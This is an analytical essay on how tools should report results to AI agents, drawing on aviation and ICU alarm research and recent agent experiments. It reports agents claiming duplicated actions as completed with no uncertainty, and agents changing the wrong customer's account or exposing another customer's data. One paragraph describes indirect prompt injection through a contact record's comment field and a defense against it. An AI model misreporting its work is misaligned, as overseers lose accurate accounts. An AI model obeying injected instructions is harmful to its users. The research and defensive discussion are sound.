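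Command-line tools also have modes, though people rarely call them that. `mv notes.txt ../archive` moves the file into `../archive` if that folder exists, and otherwise renames the file to `../archive`. The script that destroyed 883 files was written for one shell and ran in another. A harness that opens a new shell for each call would be an equivalent of the self-changing mode. If an agent ran `cd old_site` in one call and `rm -r images` in the next, it would delete the `images` folder in the new shell's starting directory.

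### Twenty pilots and a wrong mode

In a study published in 2007, Sarter and two colleagues measured how well pilots keep track of modes. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the set-up. Twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, ten captains and ten first officers, each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a device tracked their eye movements. The researchers included several events that required attention to the automation, and three times they falsified a mode label on the display to see whether the pilots would notice.

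In one event, the autopilot was in a mode called VNAV ALT during the cruise. In this mode, the aircraft holds its altitude and doesn't begin its descent at the planned point. The pilots needed to switch to VNAV PTH, which follows the planned descent. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give the results:

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
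|---|---|
| Made sure the right mode was on before the descent point | 4 |
| Looked at the wrong mode but didn't change it | 9 |
| Didn't change the mode and apparently didn't look at it | 7 |

Many of the pilots who missed the descent were surprised and didn't understand why the aircraft had stayed level. The sample is small, though all 20 pilots flew this type of aircraft professionally. If 4 of 20 pilots get something right, the true rate among such pilots could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%.

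The nine pilots in the middle row matter most for interface design. The label was correct, and they looked at it. They may not have noticed which of the similar labels it was, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what it implied for the descent. A message such as "The aircraft will not descend at the planned point" might have helped in either case, but the study didn't test such a message.

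### Available data and observable activity

Woods and Sarter distinguish between data being available, which means it exists somewhere on the panel, and observability, which depends on how much mental work a person has to do to understand the data. As a demanding test of observability, they suggest asking whether a display helps people notice more than they were looking for.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, say designers should build in two properties from the start, observability and directability. Observability means that users can see what the automation is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process, and directability means that they can redirect it when they see a need to intervene. For an agent, a deployment tool that reports "step 3 of 7, switching traffic next" would be observable, but the agent could not stop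 a bad deployment unless the tool also let it pause or cancel.

Woods and Sarter recommend cockpit displays that emphasise changes, show what should happen next and let pilots recognise abnormal patterns at a glance. They also want feedback to increase in stages as the automation nears its limits, because a single alarm at a fixed threshold tends to come too early or too late. In the China Airlines case, a display might have shown first that the automation was steering unusually, then that it was steering more and more, and finally that it could steer little further.

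According to this research, more signals can also make matters worse. A sound that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim would mostly report normal operation. Adding one indicator for each past incident would put more data on the flight deck and make it harder for the crew to find what matters.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospital alarms show what can happen when designers add signals one at a time. Monitors in intensive care track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a value leaves its set range. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in the five adult intensive-care units of a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time.

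The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were text messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems by comparing each alarm with the other recordings from the same moment. For example, an alarm for a stopped heart was false if the patient's arterial pressure still rose and fell with each beat. They found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment, so only about 12 were for episodes that needed it.

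Other studies report very different shares of false alarms. A study summarised in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* classified 2,176 alarms in a week and found 68% false and 5.5% significant enough to change a patient's treatment. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and 15.3% false. Much of this variation may come from definitions, since an alarm can correctly report a brief dip in oxygen that needs no response.

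Alarm fatigue means that staff become less responsive after hearing many alarms that are false or don't matter. Drew and colleagues recount a death in 2010 in which a monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Their study counted alarms but didn't measure how nurses responded, so it shows how many alarms there were but not how much they reduced nurses' attention.

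Their proposed remedies aim to make alarms more accurate and informative, not just less frequent. Many false alarms arose because the monitor missed heartbeats that were weak in some electrical leads but clear in others, so they recommend using all the available leads. They also recommend that a monitor signal atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, only when it begins and when it ends, because staff learn nothing new from repeated alarms for a patient who has it all the time. This resembles the advice from aviation to emphasise changes.

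### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested the effect of false alarms in 1995. Participants worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them, and the researchers varied the share of alarms that were true. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter of them.

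This is a poor strategy if missing a real alarm has serious consequences. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to a random quarter of them will miss three quarters of the real problems. Responding to every alarm would catch them all, but three in four responses would be wasted.

False alarms don't always have this effect. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues examined records of collision alerts at five US air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the alerts were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts didn't respond less often. They may not have had to rely on how often the alert had been right before, because they could judge the danger themselves by looking at the two aircraft on radar.

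People can also trust a signal too much. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes research by Skitka and colleagues in which pilots said it would be safer not to shut down an engine without further signs of fire, but then shut one down without them. In a separate study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition. An added signal can therefore cause an error that people would not otherwise have made.

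### Cockpits that stay dark

Airbus limits the number of signals by keeping most lights off. A button on the overhead panel of its airliners normally stays dark while its system works in the usual setting. An amber light appears if the system has a fault, and a white one if the crew has switched it off or chosen an unusual setting. The aircraft also holds back less urgent warnings during parts of take-off and landing, when they could distract the pilots.

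The dark panel resembles the Unix rule of silence, but it gives stronger evidence that nothing is wrong. Sensors keep monitoring the systems and will turn on a light if a fault appears later, whereas `mkdir` has already ended by the time anyone reads its empty output. The crew can also check for broken lamps by pressing a test switch that turns on all the lights. The test doesn't reveal broken sensors, so a dark panel still doesn't prove that all is well.

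The best argument for quiet tools is that silence can be informative if something checks for faults, reports the ones it finds, and gives the reader a way to check that the reporting works. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island failed the first condition because it wasn't connected to a sensor that measured the valve's position.

### Alarms that state a likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so its designer has to choose how strong the evidence must be before it sounds. Requiring less evidence catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. In a 1988 paper that Norman cites, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm display, which also indicates how likely the problem is.

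Participants tracked a moving target while judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitor also analysed the numbers and gave its estimate in colours or synthetic speech. The displays helped participants divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

A little arithmetic shows why a likelihood can be more useful than an alarm. Suppose a person can check whether a message arrived, and can repair any problem, at a cost of c. If the message is missing and nobody checks, the loss is L. With a probability p that it is missing, checking is worthwhile when

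p × L > c, or p > c / L.

Suppose a check costs €2, a lost newsletter costs €5 and a lost payment instruction costs €1,000. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of loss is above 40% for the newsletter and above 0.2% for the payment. If a tool estimates a 20% chance of loss for both, the reader should check only the payment. An alarm set to sound at 50% would stay silent for both, and skipping the payment check would save €2 but lose €200 on average. Lowering the threshold to 10% would trigger the alarm for both and waste money on checking the newsletter. No single threshold suits every reader, because the tool has no information about what the message is worth.

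The estimate has to be reasonably accurate for this to work. About one in five of the messages that a tool marks as 20% likely to be lost should actually be lost. Few tools have the records to calculate it.

### How far this applies to AI agents

An agent using tools that someone else designed is in the same position as a human operator. In 2026, researchers tested some of the parallels on language models, at least in a similar form. The 2026 experiments on tool failures did not test the parallels marked "analogy" in the table.

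| Finding about people | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Operators took a sent command for a completed action | Tested: a check of the resulting state reduced incorrect final claims in Wang's benchmark |
| Pilots saw the wrong mode and didn't act | Tested in a similar form: attaching a warning to a false count barely reduced wrong answers |
| Pilots followed an automated cue against their own judgement | Tested in a similar form: models switched to false search results on questions they had answered correctly |
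| Pilots acted as if a different mode were on | One user's report of a bash script that ran in zsh |
| People responded less after many false alarms | Analogy |
| Feedback should increase as automation nears its limits | Analogy |
| Stating a likelihood improves the response | Analogy |

The case for quiet tools is weaker for agents than for people. According to Mumaw and Billman, people's performance on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. An agent doesn't tire in this way, and every line of a tool result is part of its input unless the harness removes it. An agent with the mode label in its context therefore isn't closely comparable to the seven pilots who apparently never looked at the label. A longer context does have other drawbacks.

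A model can behave like the nine pilots who looked and did nothing, processing a warning but still reporting the number it was about. This also depends on the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol acted on such warnings far more often than GPT-5.6 Luna. A model needs information about what a failed check implies for its answer, just as the pilots needed to know what VNAV ALT would do.

Alarm fatigue probably carries over to AI agents only in part. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* attributes it to emotional overload and a loss of trust in the alarms' accuracy. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 articles and sorted the effects on nurses into physical effects, psychological vulnerability, poorer work and risks to patients. There is no good reason to expect the physical effects in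 a model. Loss of trust may carry over, because it can be a sound inference. If eight out of nine warnings are false, a careful reader, human or model, should give the next one less weight.

An agent may have too little chance to learn which warnings to ignore. A nurse learns over weeks that a monitor is faulty, but an agent starts each session without that history and may take the same false warning seriously every time. Norman later wrote that people who supervise mostly reliable automation become complacent over hundreds or thousands of hours. An agent's trust in a tool comes from its training and current context, so it may not develop the same way. A researcher could test this by giving agents 0, 10 or 50 false warnings before a true one and counting how often they act on the true one.

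Nurses who get too many alarms tend to ignore them. The existing experiments suggest that models may instead react to doubt by refusing to answer. When Dip and colleagues told GPT-5.6 models to check counts themselves, the models gave far fewer correct answers even when the tool was right. An agent that gets too many warnings might stop working rather than ignore them, and both outcomes are reasons to keep false warnings rare.

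The case for reporting more is also stronger for agents because they have no view outside their tools. The flight engineer with the fuel leak could walk to a window, and the operators at Three Mile Island had other signs of the leak, though they didn't heed them. If none of an agent's tools can resolve an operational ambiguity, paying closer attention won't resolve it either. This is true whether or not agents are comparable to pilots.

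Agents may also take a signal more literally than an operator would. An experienced pilot knows which warnings are meant for the maintenance crew. GPT-6 Astra usually left an expired login unrepaired when the error message contained a terminal command it couldn't run. The crews with automatic sensing made a comparable mistake when they acted on what the equipment showed them, but they could have looked for other signs of fire. Given a result marked "20% likely to have failed", a model might weigh the figure against the stakes or treat any mention of failure as a reason to retry. Varying the figure in an otherwise identical result would show which it does.

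The advice about display format needs adapting for models that read text. A pattern that a pilot can recognise at a glance relies on human vision and offers them little, but reporting changes and what will happen next makes sense in text too. A harness that silently retries a failing service hides the problem as the China Airlines autopilot did, because the agent sees only successes until the retries run out. A message such as "Succeeded on the third attempt" would give the agent some warning, although nobody has measured whether agents would use it.

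An agent also acts as an autopilot for the person who assigned the task. After duplicating an action, Li's agents usually reported the task as completed and listed nothing as uncertain. The research on human operators applies directly to the person reading such a report, who is in the same position as the captain of the 747.

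## Should tools made for agents report more?

Tools that report too little leave agents guessing, but reporting more doesn't guarantee that a problem gets noticed. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than 100 alarms and still missed an open valve. Adding a line to a tool result helps only if the agent reads it, uses it and doesn't lose something more useful as a result. Experiments since 2024 have measured some of these effects.

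### The case for fuller reports

A tool often has information that the agent can't easily recover later, such as whether `mkdir -p` created a folder or the folder already existed. The tool could report this by adding one word to its result.

Agents also tend to work with whatever arrives first, even when they could request more. Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from software that connects coding agents to seven online services. Results were often too long to return whole. For one type of request to a project tracker, 37% exceeded 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The software returned the first part and let the agent ask for the rest, but no agent in the logs did. The logs come from a single deployment, and nobody has confirmed the finding elsewhere.

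### The SWE-agent experiments of 2024

Yang and colleagues ran some of the earliest tests of how much a tool should show an agent. They changed one part of SWE-agent's interface at a time and had GPT-4 Turbo try to fix 300 real bugs reported in Python projects.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 18.0% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
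| Editor accepts edits without checking syntax | 15.0% |
| No editing command, only ordinary shell tools | 10.3% |
| Old results stay in full, not just the last five | 15.0% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |

The two largest drops in score among the editor and file viewer changes came from showing the agent too little file text and too much. Without the editing command, the agent changed files with shell tools that print nothing on success, whereas the standard editor shows the edited lines. The agent also scored lower when the viewer showed it the whole file.

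The syntax check adds text only when an edit would introduce a syntax error. The editor then rejects the edit and shows the error next to the affected lines. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the rejection.

These results are dated, because GPT-4 Turbo is far weaker than current models. A gap of three percentage points is nine tasks out of 300 and could easily be chance.

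### What long results cost now

A long tool result uses tokens again at every later turn, because the harness normally sends the whole conversation to the model each time. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn. They then ran 500 programming tasks both with the full history and with every result older than ten turns replaced by a short placeholder.

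| Model | Solved, full history | Solved, old results hidden | Cost per task, full history | Cost per task, old results hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | $0.51 | $0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | $0.41 | $0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 |

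Hiding old results roughly halved the cost for four of the five, and only the last drop in tasks solved was statistically significant. But the right cut-off depends on the harness. In another coding agent, OpenHands, hiding results after ten turns badly hurt performance, and the researchers had to keep 58 turns to match summarising old text. The experiment also gave the agent at least ten turns to use each result in full, so it supports removing old output more than shortening new output.

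Long output does much of its harm by filling the context window. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models with context windows of different sizes. Removing or summarising old text raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 35.7 percentage points with a 32,000-token window, but by only 2.7 points with a 128,000-token window. Without these measures, 78.7% of runs overflowed the smaller window and 8.7% overflowed the larger one. This suggests that overflow did more harm than distraction from old text, because distraction should have remained a problem in the larger window. The harness cut each result to 24,000 characters, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of one enormous result.

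Distraction still matters when a long result contains the answer. In *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions about records of a guessing game in which an agent looks for a hidden item. One search tool returned only the items that met all the agent's conditions, while another returned a full list for each condition and left the model to find the overlap. The records were similar in total length, so those with short results had many more turns.

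With the long lists, questions about the tool's output were harder, but questions about the game's own feedback were often easier because there were fewer turns to keep track of. If a tool works out the overlap itself, the model therefore doesn't have to search for it, but short results lose some of their advantage if the agent has to make hundreds of calls.

Extra text can also contain instructions. An agent that needs an email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field in which a stranger has written a command. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of such attacks below 1% by passing on only the data the agent needed and checking longer texts separately. Well-meant text can mislead too, as with the terminal command that led agents to abandon a login they could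 have repaired. But a filter that keeps only the data an agent expects may discard an unexpected warning that the agent needs.

### Forty lines of help text

Sometimes the agent itself cuts the text. Steyert-Woods (2026), in *Your CLI docs are too long. Claude stopped reading them*, describes finding this command in a transcript while rewriting the command-line program of CircleCI, a company that runs automated software tests:

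`circleci run trigger --help | head -40`

Claude had added `head -40`, which keeps only the first 40 lines. Steyert-Woods says Claude does this constantly, and considers the habit sensible when the page length is unknown. But the dropped lines included the examples, which agents copy from.

He measured all 169 help pages. They averaged 49 lines, the longest was 91, and only 15% had all their examples in the first 40 lines. Many pages gave the same fact three times, in the prose, the table of options and the examples. He removed repeated boilerplate, which saved 17 lines a page, and moved the prose to the end so that it would be lost first if a page were cut off. One page shrank from 91 lines to 42. Afterwards, every command's full list of options fitted in the first 40 lines, and about three quarters of the pages had their examples there too.

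Steyert-Woods has no figures on whether Claude completed more tasks as a result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared three levels of detail in descriptions of scientific tools and found a negligible effect on agents' scores, which suggests that the length of documentation matters little in itself. The CircleCI pages had a different problem, since part of each page never reached the model.

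Petrova and colleagues' tests support the same conclusion. They gave five models a bug report and a list of files, and asked which file contained the relevant code. A better sorting method raised the share of lists with the right file at the top from 50% to about 70%, but no model's accuracy changed significantly. The models could find the file wherever it appeared in the list. But the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, so the test is weaker evidence about agents without that instruction.

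### Keeping the full log on disk

A common compromise is to show the agent a short summary and save everything else to a file. *Shape Tool Output For Agents*, a programmer's guide, recommends this for noisy commands such as test runs, which on a large project can fill the context with lines about tests that passed. The guide suggests a wrapper that puts the failures first and writes the full log to a file such as `target/test.log`. The summary should indicate what it leaves out and where the log is, because the missing part may contain the cause of a failure.

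This saves tokens but relies on the agent to open the file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents had to run a simulation and answer a multiple-choice question about the result. The harness either pasted the simulator's report into the context or saved it to a file and returned a table of contents.

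When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read a smaller output file they had asked the simulator to create. In one case, the acidity was 2.751 in the report and 2.75065 in the agent's own file. The agent cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, which was the wrong option.

To rule out other causes, one experiment took GPT-5.2 runs in which the simulation had already finished and continued each one twice, once with the report pasted in and once with a table of contents. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. The questions were unusually sensitive to the last digit, so accuracy may drop less on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the report unopened in only about one run in ten, and neither it nor GPT-5.4 had a detectable overall loss of accuracy.

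Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but when told that the report was the authoritative file, they answered correctly about 99% of the time if they had seen the right value. Pasting in any report of up to 100,000 characters also solved most of the problem.

Agents also rarely retrieve text that the harness has hidden. In one version of the harness that Fan and colleagues built, agents could call back any hidden result. In more than half of the settings with this feature, no agent used it, and the feature did not improve accuracy. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) found no voluntary use of a memory store in 114 turns, although the store already held knowledge relevant to the task. In a separate test, however, an agent that had lost facts to repeated summaries searched the harness's files on disk to recover them. Agents may look for information they know is missing, but they have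 no reason to look for a failure that a summary omitted.

### Length and information

A result can be long without being informative. The number in "3 failed" helps an agent tell a good test run from a bad one, but a line like "Starting test runner" doesn't if the program prints it before every run, and it uses tokens each time.

In an example from Anthropic's guide to writing tools, a tool that fetches a Slack conversation returns either a detailed version of 206 tokens or a concise one of 72. The concise version leaves out identifiers that the agent needs to fetch the conversation's replies but not to summarise it. The guide recommends letting the agent choose between the two versions. Claude Code limits each tool result to 25,000 tokens by default. The guide advises developers to explain in any shortened result how to make a narrower request.

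*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) tested whether an agent does better when its context includes sample responses from its tools, collected in advance. Every version of the added material had the same number of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 3.58 percentage points more tasks with the tools' actual responses than with a list of the same calls without responses. Responses from unrelated tools made no clear difference. The gain is modest, but it came from relevant content rather than extra text.

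*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest comparison. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations match that name. The researchers varied what the search returned in this and 15 similar tasks, and counted how often the agent went ahead. They tested 36 earlier models, then three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

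| What the search returned | Earlier models that went ahead | Newest models that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One match | 79% | 93–100% |
| One match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The note was two sentences long, and the count was little more than `total_matches: 2`. The count was more useful because it depended on how many reservations matched. A search that always adds "Other reservations may also match" gives the same warning whether there are two reservations or one. With the note, the newest models mostly stopped even when only one reservation existed. With a count, they looked up the second reservation and then canceled neither.

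Many real tools don't even report the count. Zhao and colleagues used a Gemini model to examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the tools that limit their results in MCP servers and agent toolkits, about two in five did not indicate that more records existed.

Returning every match can prevent mistakes but expose other people's data. One test in a simulated online shop added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned only that customer, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Returning both customers made these mistakes much rarer. But the agents then read both profiles, and in about a third of conversations they revealed some of the other customer's data, such as an email address or order number.

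A different lookup required the user's street and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it, about the same as when the shop had only one customer with that name. The lookup never exposed the other account. These results assume that the user knows the street and gives it truthfully.

### When a distinction is worth reporting

The rule for when to check a possibly lost message also works for a tool's designer who is deciding whether to add a distinction to a result. Here p is the chance that the distinction matters on a given call, L the loss that reporting it would then prevent, and c the cost of reading it. The designer should report it when

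p × L > c.

This is a simple case of information value theory, which the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. L has to allow for agents that ignore what they read. If an agent acts on a warning half the time, the warning prevents only half the loss.

To estimate c, assume a model costs €2 per million input tokens and a result stays in the context for 40 turns. Each token of the result then costs €0.00008. This is on the high side, because some providers charge much less for text the model has already processed. The figures below are also invented.

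An agent lists a folder of 1,340 files, and the tool returns the first 200 names. The tool could add each file's size, owner and date, using 25 tokens per file. It could also add the line "Showing 200 of 1,340 files", using 10 tokens. If an agent deletes test accounts from a customer database, the tool could use 40 tokens to report how many rows it deleted, from which table, and how to restore them.

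| Extra text | Cost of reading | Chance that it matters | Loss it prevents | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, owner and date of 200 files | €0.40 | 1 in 20 | €0.01, for a second call about one file | €0.0005 |
| "Showing 200 of 1,340 files" | €0.0008 | 1 in 100 | €1, for work based on a file's supposed absence | €0.01 |
| Rows deleted, table and way to restore | €0.0032 | 1 in 1,000 | €10,000, half of a €20,000 loss | €10 |

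The file details cost 800 times what they save, so the tool should leave them out and let the agent ask for them. The line about the missing names is worth including in the same listing. For the deletion, the extra line saves about 3,000 times what it costs. It would still save as much as it costs if the agent's filter matched the wrong customers only once in three million deletions, so the designer doesn't need an accurate estimate of that risk.

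The deletion report prevents a loss only if somebody can still restore the rows. If the deletion is final, the agent needs the row count before deleting, for example from a preview that shows 4,812 matching rows when the agent expected 12. A preview that added 500 tokens would cost €0.04, which is still tiny compared with the risk.

Besides the price of tokens, c includes the loss from any drop in the chance of success. In the SWE-agent test, showing an entire file lowered that chance by 5.3 percentage points, which on a task worth €10 is an expected loss of €0.53. Nobody has measured such an effect for a single short line.

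A vague warning can also stop an agent that was right to continue. Suppose one cancellation request in 1,000 matches two reservations, an agent that goes ahead picks the wrong one half the time, and each mistake costs €300. The note that other matches may exist stops a cautious model in about 90% of cases, which saves about €0.14 per request. But it also stops about 90% of the requests with only one match, and if each needless question costs the user €1 in time, the loss is about €0.90 per request. Reporting the number of matches saves €0.15 per request without the needless questions.

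Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter standard that doesn't weigh probabilities. Before an agent acts, it must verify each assumption behind the action or have the user confirm it, unless it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. A rule based on averages could permit a rare wrong flight cancellation to avoid bothering users with questions, even though the traveller who loses the flight doesn't benefit from the tokens saved. The stricter standard is easier to defend for actions that harm other people and can't be undone than for listing files, where it would require unnecessary checks.

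### Do stronger models make fuller reports unnecessary?

Stronger models need less help deciding what to do next. Anthropic used to have Claude Code remind the model of its goal every five turns. Later models treated the reminders as instructions to stick to their original to-do list, even when they should have changed it, so the company replaced the feature. It also gave the model a search tool instead of choosing pieces of code for it in advance.

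Fan and colleagues saw a similar shift across models of different sizes. The smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, solved 25.2% of the SWE-bench tasks with a full set of file and search tools, but only 10.2% with a plain shell. The largest in the same family, with 550 billion parameters, solved 65.8% with the full set and 69.4% with the shell, and using the shell cost less than half as much.

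Better models also respond to smaller clues. Most of the earlier models in the reservation test needed to see the second record before they stopped, while the newest needed only a number. Raising the reasoning effort had the same effect within one model, gpt-oss-120b, which looked up the counted record in under 10% of runs at low effort and over 90% at high effort. The most careful model in Wang's tests likewise didn't need the added check.

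But the tool has to provide the clue. When the search returned one reservation and nothing else, the newest models had no reason to suspect a second and went ahead in at least 93% of runs, more often than the earlier models. Putting the warning in the tool's description instead of its result helped only partly, and the newest models still went ahead in 38% to 81% of runs. In the online shop, the two newest models tested changed the wrong customer's account in about one in five conversations.

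Stronger models reduce the need for long reports more than the need for informative ones. A stronger model can do without the second reservation's details if the report gives the number of reservations, and it can do without advice if the report gives the facts.

Asking the user doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. In the shop, the two newest models together changed the wrong account 14 times after questioning whether it was the right one. None of those changes followed an answer that identified the right customer, and ten followed an answer that fitted both customers.

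## What should a tool result contain, and who should add it?

The count of matching reservations helped agents because it was short and changed with the facts. A developer can design a whole result on the same principle. Take an invented command that creates a bucket, the cloud-storage equivalent of a folder:

`bucket create reports --access private --versions on`

The first option limits the bucket to the owner's team. The second makes the storage service keep old copies of overwritten files. The command sends the service three requests, which create the bucket, set its access and turn on versioning. A new bucket is public until the second request succeeds.

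### Five outcomes and two results

The old version of the command prints one of two lines, although five different things can happen.

| Outcome | What exists afterwards | Old result |
|---|---|---|
| Created | A new private bucket | "Bucket reports is ready", exit code 0 |
| Already present and identical | A private bucket from last month | "Bucket reports is ready", exit code 0 |
| Already present but different | A colleague's public bucket | "Bucket reports is ready", exit code 0 |
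| Partly done | A new bucket that is still public | "Error: request failed", exit code 1 |
| Unknown | Perhaps a bucket, perhaps nothing | "Error: request failed", exit code 1 |

An agent that reads "ready" may upload salary records to the bucket, and this would publish them if the bucket is a colleague's public one. An agent that gets the error message may tell its user that it created nothing, even though a public bucket called `reports` now exists.

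Suppose the service creates the bucket but is too busy to set the access. The redesigned command then returns this:

```json
{
  "effect": "created",
  "matches_request": false,
  "state": {"access": "public", "versions": "on"},
  "read": {"source": "separate settings request", "at": "2026-12-05T10:14:09Z"},
  "not_read": [],
  "safe_next": ["bucket set reports --access private"]
}
```

The same fields cover all five outcomes:

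| Outcome | `effect` | `matches_request` | `state` | `safe_next` | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created | `created` | true | Private, versions on | None needed | 0 |
| Already present and identical | `none` | true | Private, versions on | None needed | 0 |
| Already present but different | `none` | false | Public, versions on | Look up the owner and contents | 3 |
| Partly done | `created` | false | Public, versions on | Set the access to private | 4 |
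| Unknown | `unknown` | unknown | No bucket found yet | Repeat the call with key `a7f3` | 5 |

### What each field is for

The first field reports what this call changed, as kubectl and Ansible already do, and the second reports whether the requested state now holds. The agent needs both because the third and fourth outcomes leave the same public bucket behind. The agent can reasonably change the bucket's settings in the fourth outcome, because its own call created the bucket, but in the third a change could lock out the colleague's readers.

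`state` contains the settings the command read after its last write, and `read` shows how and when it read them. The result stays in the agent's context, so an agent that returns to the bucket two hours later can tell from the time that its information is two hours old.

The `not_read` field lists any requested setting that the command couldn't check. Some accounts have permission to turn on versions but not to check whether they are on. Without this field, the agent might assume that a missing setting is off. A tool that returns records needs a similar notice when it leaves some out.

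`safe_next` is the riskiest field. Naming the call to repeat helped agents after rate limits, but many gave up when given a terminal command they couldn't run. The field should list only calls that this agent can make. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can do this for its own tools because the protocol lets the tool list depend on the permissions sent with each request. "Safe" means only that the call won't duplicate or undo anything, not that the user still wants the bucket.

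The outcome is unknown when the command looks for the bucket and doesn't find it, but the first request may still be in progress. The command then returns the idempotency key it used so the agent can safely repeat the call. If the service has a documented maximum request time, the result should include the time after which "not found" becomes conclusive.

The exit codes protect an agent that overlooks the fields. If the agent joins the upload to the command with `&&`, the shell runs the upload only if the bucket matches the request.

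The whole result is roughly 100 tokens long. At the price assumed earlier, keeping it in the context for 40 turns costs less than a cent, which is minor compared with the harm of publishing salary records. A sentence such as "Created `reports`, but it is still public" would work about as well for the model. Ray and Goyal found no clear difference between prose and labelled fields with the same content. Labelled fields mainly help the harness and scripts, which can act on them without interpreting language.

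Mehan found something similar when he added a machine-readable cause code to the 21 failed results he showed to two small models. One model's count of preferred responses went from 42 to 39 out of 105, and the other's went from 6 to 5. The code didn't help either model, though larger models might make better use of it.

### A "verified" field needs a real read

If the developer sets `"verified": true` whenever the service answers the create request with status 200, the field only repeats the status code under a more convincing name. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same fault, because it indicated only that the signal to close the valve had been sent.

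A false "verified" field can be worse than no field, because it can lead an agent to stop checking. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new buckets end up public by mistake, and an agent that receives a plain "ready" checks the settings half the time. It leaves about 50 buckets public, but if the field leads it to stop checking, it leaves all 100 public. These rates are invented, but any agent that sometimes checks could miss more mistakes if it relies on a false "verified" instead.

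A command can also fill `state` from the wrong source, such as the settings in the agent's request or a stored copy that the service refreshes every few minutes. Developers can test whether the command copied the request by pausing it after its last write, making the bucket public by hand, and resuming it. If the result still contains `private`, the command didn't read the bucket's current settings.

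Reading the actual state is especially useful when an action is only partly done. In a secondary test of 27 matched pairs, Wang had the tool overstate how much of a task it had completed. Adding a check of the resulting state raised the share of agents' final claims that were correct by 51.9 percentage points. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 25.9 to 77.8 points.

### Structured results and hints in MCP

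A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can return all these fields in a result's `structuredContent`. The tool's developer can also publish an output schema, a formal description of the fields. The server must follow this schema, and clients should check that it does. Since July 2026, MCP has allowed any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, so the bucket tool's schema can require a reading time whenever `state` contains a setting.

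A schema checks form, not truth. `"access": "private"` passes the check even if the bucket is public.

The protocol also recommends a text copy of the structured data for older clients, and the two versions can differ. In one of the specification's examples, a tool lists two users, and the text gives their names and email addresses but omits the identifiers included in the structured data. A harness that passed on only the text would leave out the identifiers the agent needs for its next call.

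The protection is weakest for errors. Mehan notes that MCP's TypeScript library doesn't check a result against the schema if the error flag is set. Results for partly done and unknown outcomes would normally have that flag set, so a missing `effect` field would go unnoticed in the cases where it matters most. A proposal to bring structured errors under a schema was still open in late August 2026.

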